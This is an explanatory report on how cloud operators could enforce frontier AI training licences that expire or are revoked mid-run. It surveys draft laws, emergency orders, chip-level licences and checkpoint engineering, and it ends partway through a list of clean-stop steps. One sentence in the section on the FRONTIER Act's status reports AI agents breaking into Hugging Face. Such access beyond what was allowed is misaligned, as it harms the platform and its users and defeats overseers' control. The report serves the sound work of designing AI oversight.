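# What cloud operators should do when a frontier AI training licence expires or is revoked mid-run

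## The licence, the cloud operator and the running job

A training licence is a proposed permit that a company would need before training one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Such training occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The company that trains the model, the developer, often rents those chips from a cloud operator, which owns or runs the data centre. Several proposals would have the operator enforce the licence by refusing chips to a developer without one and withdrawing them from a developer that lost one. The issuer of the licence could be a national regulator or an international body. A licence can expire, or the issuer can suspend or revoke it, while the job is still running, and "lapse" here means any of these three events. No international training licence is in force as of December 2026, so no operator has yet had to deal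 with the lapse of one.

### The training run

A frontier training run is the computing job that produces one of the most capable models, and it has two phases. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of text, often a large share of the useful internet. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. In 2024 pretraining still took the vast majority of the computing, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for a US approval regime modelled on aircraft certification. Reinforcement learning has since become a large job of its own. It can continue for months and has no fixed end point, since the developer stops when further gains no longer justify the computing or when it wants to release the model.

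The two phases also use chips differently. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, assumes that pretraining achieves 15 to 35 per cent of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning only 5 to 20 per cent, because much of reinforcement learning is running the model to produce attempts. At the middle of each range, the same number of operations would take about twice as long in reinforcement learning on the same chips.

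In both phases the job regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of everything needed to resume training from a given step. The developer can restart from a checkpoint after a fault. It can also test the checkpoint, which contains a working but less trained model. Pythia, a family of 16 openly published language models, includes 154 checkpoints for each model. An interrupted run therefore leaves behind a model that has some value and may be dangerous, depending on how far training had got.

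Training runs last several months and are getting longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of runs for notable models has grown by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010, and by about 1.4 a year at the frontier. Its *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* projects year-long runs around 2029, with a range of 2026 to 2036, and treats a year as a practical ceiling. Epoch AI derives such ceilings from a simple model of opportunity cost. Because chips and algorithms keep improving, a developer planning a run beyond a certain length would do better to start later. The longer a run lasts, the more likely it is that a licence will expire or a government will change its mind before the run finishes.

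*Governing Through the Cloud*, the 2024 paper discussed below, estimates that a run of 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Epoch AI assumes, the run would cost between $190 million and $390 million, or roughly $2 million to $4 million a day. This is consistent with Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's data to July 2026 and puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of 2023 dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Such figures carry substantial uncertainty. Epoch AI projects that the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues.

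When a run stops, the developer saves on electricity, but the chips and staff still cost money. Epoch AI attributes 47 to 67 per cent of the cost of developing a model to hardware, 29 to 49 per cent to research staff and only 2 to 6 per cent to energy. However, the final run accounts for less than half of a developer's spending on computing, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Experiments and other development work take the rest.

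### What the licence would say

*Certified Safe* gives the fullest account of such a document. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would review any model that a developer planned to train on more than 10^26 operations. The developer would submit the model's design and training data, a timeline with the exact number of operations, predictions of the model's capabilities at successive checkpoints, its safety measures, and the security of every site involved. If the regulator accepted the submission, it would issue a Training Authorization. The entries that matter to a cloud operator are the model the developer may train, the amount of computing it may use, the permitted data centres or providers, and the timeline.

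Under the timeline in *Certified Safe*, a developer that misses a deadline risks a delay to its final certification but does not automatically lose permission to train. Hard end dates come from proposals to build the licence into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would not carry out a very large run without a cryptographic licence, and suggests making the licence short-lived so that the authority can revoke it by not issuing the next one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving each chip a fixed number of operations instead of an end date, after which the chip slows sharply or stops. In either design, the run ends if the issuer does nothing, and an operator watching the chips stop could not tell whether the issuer had revoked the licence or was late renewing it.

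Proposals differ widely on which training runs need permission. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for international agreements and finds that only four set numerical thresholds. Three of those four have a middle band in which a run needs a licence or monitoring, and they ban runs above it. The band starts at 10^25 operations in two of the plans and at 10^22 in the third. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, also sets the threshold for its training licence at 10^25. It adds a separate compute licence for cloud providers and data centres above a certain capacity, so these operators would have their own licences to protect.

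An international licensing system would probably grow out of national ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that countries first require approval before a frontier training run, and that an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, then harmonise and monitor those rules.

Governments have not got that far. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). In November the United States, the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI technology and infrastructure, but such commitments still have to be turned into coherent rules, according to The National's *AI needs more than market forces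 to keep it safe* (2026). The newest step is a set of ten principles that developers themselves signed up to, which LaCasse reported on 4 December in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The UN General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December, but who would have the power to enforce international rules is still unsettled, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. Even *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains a draft treaty, concedes that the political will for it does not yet exist.

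National powers come closer, though none amounts to a licence to train:

- In June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from an Anthropic model that was already public, a step that Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls a de facto licensing regime.
- Bipartisan bills in Congress would create mechanisms to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, but they have not become law, as Tam notes in *United States*.
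- Under a California law in effect since January 2026, which Tam also describes, large developers must make their safety frameworks public and notify the authorities of critical incidents.
- New York will impose similar duties from January 2027 under its RAISE Act, and Illinois will require a yearly independent audit from 2028.
- The European Union's AI Act already places binding duties on developers.

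### Why the cloud operator

The case for using the cloud operator as enforcer rests largely on *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). The paper points out that large training runs need great numbers of chips in one place, that few companies can afford to build such sites, and that each of these companies serves several developers. A regulator that works through them deals with only a handful of firms and can ignore nearly all of their customers, since only the very largest jobs matter. Governments already use companies in other industries as enforcers, requiring banks to check who their customers are and stop illicit payments, and airlines to refuse boarding to some passengers.

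The paper gives four roles to compute providers, its term for both cloud operators and firms that run large data centres for their own use. Its feasibility judgements date from 2024.

| Role | What the operator does | Feasibility, according to Heim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects the buildings, machines and networks that hold the model | Adequate against opportunistic thieves, inadequate against state-backed ones |
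| Record keeper | Keeps records of customers and their use of chips | High; operators already do this for billing |
| Verifier | Checks who the customer is, what kind of job is running and how much computing it has used | Likely for very large jobs; not possible for details of code or data |
| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off a customer's access to chips | High for a whole account; not possible for a particular model |

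Under this scheme, an operator could refuse to provide chips until the developer proves that it has approval, slow a job down while a regulator investigates, reduce the number of chips, or shut the customer out entirely. Heim and colleagues also suggest that operators should be able to pause a run that uses more computing than its approval permits.

However, the technical ability to halt a training run does not give a government the legal authority to order it. The paper examined the United States under Executive Order 14110, a 2023 order on AI that President Trump rescinded in January 2025. Even under that order, the government had no explicit power to make a provider halt a foreign customer's training run because someone might misuse the model later, and it had even less power over domestic customers. Heim and colleagues conclude that halting runs would require new legal authority, a process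 for appeal and corrective action, formal rules on who may use chips at what scale, and official channels between regulators and operators. They leave open what an operator should do with a job that is already running when its licence expires or is revoked.

The operator's own interests weaken the scheme. Google trains its models in its own data centres, and other leading developers have close financial ties to their providers, so both sides have a reason to report falsely. The paper proposes counting a company's internal use as if it were a customer's and adding outside scrutiny, with protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic has since disclosed about $900 billion in future commitments to buy and lease computing and infrastructure, according to Turner's *Navigating Cross-border Disputes In The AI Industrial Revolution* (2026). An operator that has built data centres on the strength of such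 contracts will not be a neutral enforcer when ordered to switch off the customer.

### How little the operator sees

Operators know who pays, how many chips the customer has reserved and for how long. They can usually measure power draw and the traffic between machines, and some record how hard each chip is working. By design, they do not see the customer's code, data or training settings.

An operator can probably recognise a large pretraining job by its outward signs, because it keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, communicates in regular patterns and exchanges little traffic with the outside world. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished ten types of AI job with 95 per cent accuracy. They warn that researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves, in tidier conditions than a commercial data centre's, and that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when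 each false alarm goes to a regulator.

An operator can also estimate how much computing a job has used by multiplying the chips' peak speed by the hours of use and an assumed utilisation rate. If it applied a pretraining rate to a reinforcement learning job, it could overstate the operations by a factor of two or more, and might wrongly conclude that the developer had broken its compute limit. Operators can use the same accounting after a run stops. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that they keep a register of jobs and show that enough of their chip-hours went to something other than a large training run.

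Of the four entries in a licence, the operator can check the place and the dates and estimate the computing, but it cannot check which model is in training. If a developer runs several jobs on one account, the operator can cut off the account but has to rely on the developer to say which job the licence covers. The operator also cannot tell whether a model has become dangerous. Confidential computing, a set of chip features that let a customer prove facts about a job without exposing the rest, may eventually solve part of this problem, but in 2024 nobody had fully validated it for the purpose. A single operator may also host only part of the job. According to Epoch AI, Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, across several clusters of chips. If different companies ran the clusters, stopping the job in one might leave the rest of the run going.

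### Five causes of lapse

A running job can lose its licence for very different reasons, and a response that suits one can be badly wrong for another.

1. Expiry with a renewal pending. The developer applied, and the issuer has not yet decided.
2. Expiry with no application. The developer forgot, gave up on renewal, or hoped that nobody would notice.
3. Suspension over paperwork or a breach without danger, such as a late report or a missed audit.
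4. Suspension or revocation because the model or the run looks dangerous. *Certified Safe* gives an example: a third of the way through training, the model already matches the best in the world and the developer expects it to improve substantially.
5. Withdrawal for political reasons. A government that has a say in the licence withdraws it to gain something from another state or to punish a company, whatever the state of the run.

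The operator will often be unable to tell whether a government ended a licence because of real danger or for political reasons. A government with a political motive has reason to cite danger, and the operator cannot look inside the model to check. The rules for signing a licence also matter. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a licence might need signatures from all, or a majority, of a group of governments. If all must sign, any one of them can end a run by declining to renew.

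### What the operator can do

Before acting, an operator has to confirm that the notice of the lapse came from the issuer and applies to this job. It then has six possible responses.

- Immediate stop: the operator cuts the job off at once, and the developer loses all the work since the last checkpoint.
- Clean stop: the job first writes a complete checkpoint, then shuts down in order.
- Grace period: training lawfully continues for a fixed time after the lapse.
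- Hold: training stops, but the operator keeps the checkpoint, and perhaps the reserved chips, until the issuer decides.
- Escrow: a third party keeps the checkpoint, or the keys to it, and releases it only on agreed conditions.
- Deletion: the operator destroys every copy of the checkpoint that it holds, which no later ruling can undo and which does not reach copies stored elsewhere.

The first three determine when training ends, and the others determine what happens to the partly trained model, so most lapses require a decision on both.

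## What licensing proposals and draft laws say about stopping a run

The proposals for a training licence describe how a developer gets one in much more detail than how it loses one. The most detailed rules on stopping a run come from a US bill, the FRONTIER Act, which does not create a training licence. These texts mainly cover who may order a stop, on what evidence and for how long. They leave most of the cloud operator's choices to regulations or contracts, or do not assign them to anyone.

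### Permits to train

In *Certified Safe*, the regulator keeps supervising the run after granting the Training Authorization. While the model trains, the regulator and the developer list the requirements the model must meet before anyone can legally deploy it, and plan experiments for each one. A lapse mid-run would interrupt that work as well as the training.

*Certified Safe* also recommends testing checkpoints to assess how predictable and manageable training is. A model far ahead of the developer's predictions would give the regulator a reason to call a halt. The proposal's summary sets no notice period or maximum length for a halt and gives the provider no instructions. The first of its five main challenges is unsanctioned use of a model, for instance inside the company that made it. A halt would not remove that danger, because the developer would still have the last checkpoint, which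 is a working model.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group, published a complete model bill in April 2024, which the blogger thezvi reviewed section by section in *RTFB*. The bill would create a federal agency and sort AI models into four tiers of concern. Medium-concern models would initially be those trained with at least 10^24 operations. Their developers would have to register each training run in advance, giving the maximum compute, the expected scores on a set of benchmarks and the location, including any cloud service. They would then have to test the model every month. If it scored 80 per cent on any of the listed benchmarks, the developer would have to report the result and stop training, because the model would count as high-concern and need a permit.

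The developer's own test result triggers this stop, without a decision by the agency. An operator that cannot see test results would have to rely on the developer to report them honestly. To continue, the developer would apply for a permit, and a randomly chosen panel of three judges would consider the application within 60 days. The draft allows for the agency lacking the capacity to meet that deadline. A developer that lost could go to an appeal board and then to the courts. A run that crossed the benchmark limit could therefore stand idle for two months or longer.

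thezvi objects that the appeals protect against the wrong mistake. Criminal courts give the accused several chances because convicting an innocent person is the worse error, whereas here the worse error would be to let someone train a dangerous model. The objection has most force for a run that looks dangerous. For a suspension over paperwork, or one with a political motive, an appeal is the developer's main protection.

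High-concern models would need four separate permits, for hardware, training, model weights and deployment. (The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they make up the model itself.) Two of these permits matter for a lapse in ways that a single licence would not:

- The hardware permit covers a specific collection of machines, and the agency would judge applications on customer checks, cybersecurity and protection against theft. These are tasks for whoever runs the data centre, so a cloud operator would probably need a permit of its own. A job could then lose its legal basis because the operator's permit had ended, although the developer's was in order. ControlAI's separate compute licence would create the same possibility.
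- The weights permit covers one particular set of weights. The end of a training permit would therefore not settle whether the developer may keep the checkpoint. If the weights permit described only the finished model, a developer stopped halfway might hold a checkpoint that no permit covered.

The bill would also let the President declare an emergency of up to a year over an AI-related risk to national security. An extension would need approval from Congress. During the emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize model weights, limit access to hardware or impose a general moratorium. Anyone who ignored an emergency order and failed to take the steps in their power to comply would commit a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. As thezvi describes the bill, this could include an operator that left the chips running.

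Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the proposal an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that the government would forbid an activity in advance instead of punishing harm afterwards. thezvi defends the emergency powers, arguing that a president must have some lawful way to shut down a truly dangerous AI project. He is less comfortable with the permit process, in which the agency could weigh an applicant's reputation, because he fears that officials could use this discretion to favour insiders or refuse a permit to somebody they disliked. This discretion would also make it harder to tell whether a decision was made for safety or political reasons.

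The Center for AI Policy's revised bill, in *Model Legislation* (2025), keeps permits, hardware monitoring and emergency powers but bases the permits on independent private audits. ControlAI's brief includes losing a licence and deleting systems among its sanctions. Deletion may suit a developer that deliberately trained a forbidden model, but after a missed deadline it would destroy work that might have been lawful again within days.

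### The emergency order in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July, would not require a developer to get approval before starting a run of more than 10^26 operations. Under section 8, however, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

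The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping somebody develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon with assistance that is not publicly available, acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". A late report or a missed audit would not meet this test, and neither would most political disputes if the Secretary applied it honestly.

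An order can cover all or part of the work. It can restrict particular people, purposes or means of access, and it can depend on whether the developer has certain safeguards in place. The Secretary could therefore let training continue on condition that the developer improved its security. Every order must identify the model, describe the source of the danger and any corrective action that would remove it, and state the conditions for lifting the order.

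An order to stop a run would go through these stages:

- Before the order: the Secretary gives the developer notice, a chance to cure the problem and a chance to be heard. The Secretary can skip this step by determining in writing that the danger is too imminent, but must then offer a chance to cure promptly after the order.
- Day 0: the Secretary serves a provisional order on the developer, based on a preliminary determination. It takes effect immediately.
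- Day 10: the developer's time to apply for an expedited hearing runs out. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of receiving an application.
- Day 45: the provisional order ends, unless the Secretary has already replaced it with a final one. It ends sooner if seven days pass after the hearing decision without a final order, so a developer that applies on the day of service can shorten it to 37 days.
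- Day 135: a final order issued on day 45 ends. Final orders last 90 days and need a full written finding. The Secretary can renew them for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time based on current facts.

One provisional order and one final order could together stop a run for about four and a half months, longer than the 90 days that Heim and colleagues estimate for a whole run of 10^26 operations. The Secretary could not extend the first stage with repeated provisional orders, because a second one against similar work would need materially different facts.

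The developer can ask the Secretary at any time to lift the order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift it if the developer has met the stated conditions or the danger has passed. At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it, but the hearing officer may be someone the Secretary has chosen.

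Until the Secretary issues a final order, courts could hear only constitutional challenges. After that, a developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within 10 days. The court could overturn the order only on narrow grounds, such as that it was arbitrary or unlawful, and filing the suit would not suspend the order. These rules would prevent a developer from continuing a dangerous run during the lawsuit. But if the order was mistaken, the developer could lose up to 45 days before any court considered whether the evidence was good enough.

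Section 8 would also be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would limit improvised orders, but the government could still use other powers if it gave a different reason. Whether the clause would have blocked the June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic depends on the grounds for that order.

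Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI and supports the bill, wants the government to have tools to push a company to fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Without them, the Secretary would have few options between a fine and an emergency order. Milder tools would also let the government interrupt a training run on the basis of weaker evidence.

### Registration and its yearly renewal

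The FRONTIER Act's closest equivalent to an expiring licence is a registration. A large frontier developer, one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, could not develop or operate a frontier model without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement would list the developer's name, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the developer would have to renew it every year, or sooner if it sold a frontier model or the information changed materially. A privately held company would have to list every owner with a stake of 5 per cent or more, so a large new investor could make the statement out of date mid-run.

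No official has to approve the statement, so a renewal cannot be delayed awaiting approval, which removes one of the most common reasons a licence might expire during a run. The penalty for having no current statement is $10,000 a day. That is 0.25% to 0.5% of the daily cost of a run costing $2 million to $4 million a day, so a developer that had forgotten to renew would lose far less by paying the penalty than by stopping. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction to enforce the registration rules, but the bill does not stop a run automatically.

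The only true licence in the bill is for verifiers. The very largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. If the government revoked the verifier's licence, the developer would need a new verifier, and the bill sets no period for finding one. Regulations could add such a period, but without one, a training run might fall out of compliance because of the verifier's failure.

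### Whether an emergency order reaches the cloud operator

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan mentions cloud operators or compute providers. But an emergency order under the Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and any other person who has actual notice of the order and "acts in concert or participation" with them in the suspended work. That wording could plausibly cover an operator that knew of the order and kept supplying chips for the training run. No court has interpreted the wording in this setting, and an operator might argue that it only rents out machines.

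The penalties would discourage it from testing that argument. A person bound by an order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million for each day they violated it. Wilful violation would carry a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison.

The operator's duty would begin when it learned of the order, but the bill does not ensure that anyone would tell the operator. The Secretary serves the order on the developer. The bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders. An operator could therefore host a suspended run for up to 45 days without knowing. Requiring the Secretary to serve the order on the operator at the same time would be a simple improvement.

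An order takes effect when it is served, but it must include a timeline for compliance, which is the closest the bill comes to a grace period. The Secretary could use the timeline to give a developer enough time to stop the run cleanly, or longer if the danger allowed. The bill sets no minimum or maximum, so an operator would have to follow whatever timeline the order specified.

The bill contains no rule on whether to keep or delete the checkpoint. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from storing a model, but section 8 lets the Secretary restrict only development, deployment and internal use. So an order to stop training would probably leave the developer free to keep the checkpoint and the operator free to store it. Unless the Secretary provided otherwise, the order would also cover any model made by modifying the suspended one, and any later model trained in substantial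 part on its weights or outputs. A developer therefore could not evade the order by copying the checkpoint to another data centre and continuing training under a new name.

The definitions leave some doubt about whether a run that has not yet reached the threshold is covered. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, while a frontier developer includes a company that has only "initiated the training" of such a model. The second definition suggests that Congress could intend to cover runs in progress. A developer whose run had reached 4 × 10^25 operations might still argue that there was no frontier model for the Secretary to suspend.

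### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act is not law, and its text is changing. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Representative Suhas Subramanyam urged the House committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September the bill was before the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill might be eligible for a floor vote in December (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

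Under the new summary Trahan released on 19 November, state laws stricter than the federal one would survive. The sponsors had not released the full revised text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Until they do, the July version is the only basis for judging the details of section 8.

Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress does not pass by early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) find in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of AI legislation is still unclear. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes bipartisan support for ideas ranging from mandatory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence, but warns that a Republican White House makes the outcome uncertain.

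### Laws without a licence: California and the European Union

California's SB 1047 went further than the FRONTIER Act in its requirements for operators. The state legislature passed it in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. When a customer bought enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator of the computing cluster would have had to identify the customer and be able to promptly shut down all the resources the customer was using to train or run models. This matched what Heim and colleagues consider feasible, since an operator can cut off a whole account more easily than a single model.

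The bill would have required operators to be able to shut down a run, but it did not set out when they had to do so. Developers would have had to describe, in a safety protocol, the conditions under which they would shut down their own models. Neither duty was tied to a licence that could expire. An operator's decision to stop a run would therefore have depended on its contract, its own judgement or a court order.

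The European Union's AI Act is in force, but its main power over general-purpose models seems to come too late to stop a training run. The European Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The last three measures concern models already on the market, and the Act excludes research, testing and development before that point. The Commission could have a released model withdrawn while the company continued training its successor.

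Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold for systemic risk, which the Act presumes a model meets if its training uses more than 10^25 operations. Because developers plan their computing in advance, the Commission might learn of a run before it ends. The Act's rules for general-purpose models do not require the cloud operator to stop a customer's job.

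### Bans and chips that stop by themselves

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research group that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. Its 2025 paper *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes the technical measures that governments would need for a coordinated halt. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training above a fixed amount of computing and put smaller runs under supervision. A run above the limit that was under way when the treaty took effect would become unlawful, as if its licence had lapsed, but there would be no licence to renew. A grace period long enough to finish the run would defeat the treaty's purpose.

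With chip-level licences, the operator would not decide when a run stops. Under the short-lived licences in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, chips keep running until the current licence ends. With a 30-day licence, a run could continue for up to 30 days after the authority had decided to stop it. That delay might be reasonable after a paperwork failure but dangerous if the authority was concerned about the model itself.

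Shorter licences reduce this delay but create more chances of an accidental stop. A 90-day run on weekly licences would need 13 of them, and a technical fault or a slow official could interrupt the run at any renewal.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes an allowance of operations. A paused job uses none of its allowance, so a developer that stopped for a safety test would not lose permission while it waited. The developer could also estimate when the allowance would run out and save a checkpoint beforehand. But an allowance alone would not let the authority stop a run that turns dangerous early, so the authority would need a separate way to switch the chips off.

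### Expiry, grace periods, checkpoints and compensation

A clause may be missing for several reasons. The text may create no training licence, and so have no expiry to regulate. Its drafters may have left the details to regulators, as CAIP did with most of its permit criteria, or relied on general law. Other licensed industries often have a timely renewal rule, which keeps a licence in force while the issuer decides on an application filed in time. A general statute can supply that rule even if the licensing law omits it. A developer might also claim compensation under constitutional or contract law even if the bill offers none.

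The full text of the FRONTIER Act contains no rule on compensation for lost compute. The account of the CAIP bill by thezvi mentions no renewal rule, but this is weaker evidence because he skipped the standard administrative provisions, where one might appear. In either case, an operator that wanted to give a developer extra time would need authority from an instruction by the issuer or from some other law. A contract with the developer would not be enough, because a private agreement cannot make unlicensed training lawful.

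| Text | Expiry | Grace period | Partly trained model | Compensation for lost compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe*, summary | A timeline for training, but no renewal procedure | None | Capability estimates at checkpoints; no rule on keeping or deleting them | None |
| CAIP's 2024 bill, as described by thezvi | A declared timeframe for the run; no renewal rule | None | Separate permit for weights; seizure possible in an emergency | None |
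| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Yearly registration; emergency orders end after fixed periods | A chance to cure in most cases, and a compliance timeline in every order | No rule on keeping or deleting; ban on further training extends to modified and derived models | None |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No licence to expire | None; operators must be able to shut down promptly | No duty to delete after a shutdown | None |
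| EU AI Act | No training licence to expire | None for a run | Withdrawal and recall apply to models on the market | None |
| Chip-level licences | Built in, by date or by number of operations | The time left on the current licence | Depends on whether the developer saved a checkpoint before the chips stopped | Outside the mechanism |

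## Stopping at once or allowing a grace period: the engineering and the cost

None of the proposals or bills sets a notice period for the cloud operator, so an operator that learned of a lapse would have to decide for itself how quickly it could stop the job without destroying the work. Large training runs often stop and restart for reasons unrelated to licences, so engineers have published detailed data on this. The data suggest that an operator could end most runs within an hour and lose little computing. The larger loss comes afterwards, when chips stand idle while somebody decides whether training may continue.

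### What a complete checkpoint holds

A complete checkpoint has four parts:

- The weights.
- The optimiser state. The optimiser is the part of the training software that adjusts the weights, and it keeps running averages of past adjustments to decide the size of the next one. A common type needs about six times as much memory as the weights, according to Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*.
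- The random-number state. Training uses random numbers, for example to shuffle data, and the saved state lets the same sequence continue.
- The position in the training data, so that the resumed job neither skips text nor repeats it.

A developer that kept only the weights could run the model or train it further, but could not resume the same training run exactly.

Every machine must also save its state from the same training step. *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on locating faults in large runs, describes a checkpoint as a globally consistent recovery point. Each chip holds only a slice of the model, and slices from different steps do not fit together. An operator therefore cannot make a checkpoint by switching machines off one at a time and copying what each one holds.

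A small project in 2026 went through something close to a lapse when its cloud account ran out of money, which froze all the machines. The project, described in *What You Can't See Is What You Learn* (Marincat, 2026), was training small language-model systems on rented consumer graphics cards. Marincat later restored the parameters, optimiser state and random-number state, resumed exactly where the jobs had stopped, and verified that every affected model finished at the planned 20,000 steps. Other interruptions did more damage. One provider ended a job without warning, and Marincat had to rerun it from the beginning. One finished checkpoint was stranded on a machine that nobody could reach.

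Marincat's systems had only about 4.3 million trainable parameters, but engineers can also check for exact resumption on much larger runs. ByteDance's engineers sometimes roll a run back several steps after a restart and confirm that the model's error matches the earlier curve bit for bit.

A saved run can also move to other machines. *ByteCheckpoint* (2024) describes a system that redivides the saved state when loading it, so a job can resume on a different arrangement of chips. An operator could therefore rent the chips to somebody else during a hold, and the checkpoint would still be usable. The same flexibility would help a developer continue the run at another data centre, so custody of the checkpoint matters.

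### How often large runs save, stop and restart

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days on about 16,000 chips. Of these interruptions, 419 were unexpected, mostly because of faulty hardware. Automated systems dealt with nearly all of them, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. The run still spent more than 90 per cent of its time on useful training. *Checkmate* (2025) calculates that, with a checkpoint every 30 minutes, each failure lost 15 minutes of work on average, half the interval between checkpoints. On 16,384 chips, that is 4,096 chip-hours.

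Larger runs fail more often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 chips. In ordinary training one failed chip stops all the others, and a restart at this scale takes up to 10 minutes, so the chips would do useful work only 44 per cent of the time. Meta's engineers therefore divided the job into 10 to 20 groups of chips, each holding a full copy of the model, so that a failure stops only one group. In a test on 98,000 chips this raised useful time to 80 per cent. The job writes the weights and optimiser state to permanent storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes.

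This design affects two of the enforcement options from *Governing Through the Cloud*. Taking away some of the chips would stop an ordinary training job, but a job of Meta's type would continue with fewer groups. If a run were spread over several companies' data centres, an operator hosting a single group would still hold the whole model. To stop such a run, the issuer would have to notify every operator involved.

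Developers also stop their own runs on purpose. Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 manual restarts in three months across ByteDance's training jobs, about 17 per cent of all incidents, mostly to change code or data. Restarting a job on 10,000 chips often took more than 10 minutes. ByteDance's newer system saves a checkpoint after every step, which takes less than 0.9 per cent of training time, and a three-month job on 9,600 chips spent up to 97 per cent of its time on useful training. However, the system keeps these copies in the memory and local disks of the training machines. If an operator cut the power and gave the machines to another customer, the copies would be lost and the developer would have to resume from an older one in permanent storage.

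*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives similar figures for a much smaller cluster of 504 chips. Each save took 18 to 32 seconds, and the job saved every 1.4 to 3.3 hours, depending on the phase of training. Twenty-three abnormal stops lost an average of 0.98 hours each, and reloading everything took a median of 31 minutes.

The same cluster also had a minor licensing failure. After staff replaced faulty hardware, nobody renewed the software licences for the chips, so some machines could not rejoin the pool. The job needed 60 machines at once, and automatic restarts failed for hours. The team then switched to floating licences, which are not tied to particular machines.

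### A clean stop, step by step

Engineers distinguish crashes from planned interruptions, for which the training system gets notice (*TrainMover*, 2024). An expiry can always be a planned interruption because the licence gives the date. A revocation may arrive without warning, but the operator can turn it into a planned interruption by giving the developer a short deadline. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that one team lost less progress after it began saving more often and added a way to save current results before ending a job.

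Cloud companies already give notice when they reclaim spot instances, which are machines rented at a discount on the condition that the company can take them back. Amazon gives two minutes, and Google and Microsoft have promised as little as 30 seconds. Thirty seconds would barely cover a save on the 504-chip cluster, and a single training step on 100,000 chips takes about 20 seconds. An hour would give a frontier run ample time to finish a step, write the checkpoint and verify the copy.

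A clean stop would go in this order:

1. Notice. The operator confirms the lapse with the issuer, tells the developer and sets a deadline. The developer identifies the job that the licence covers.
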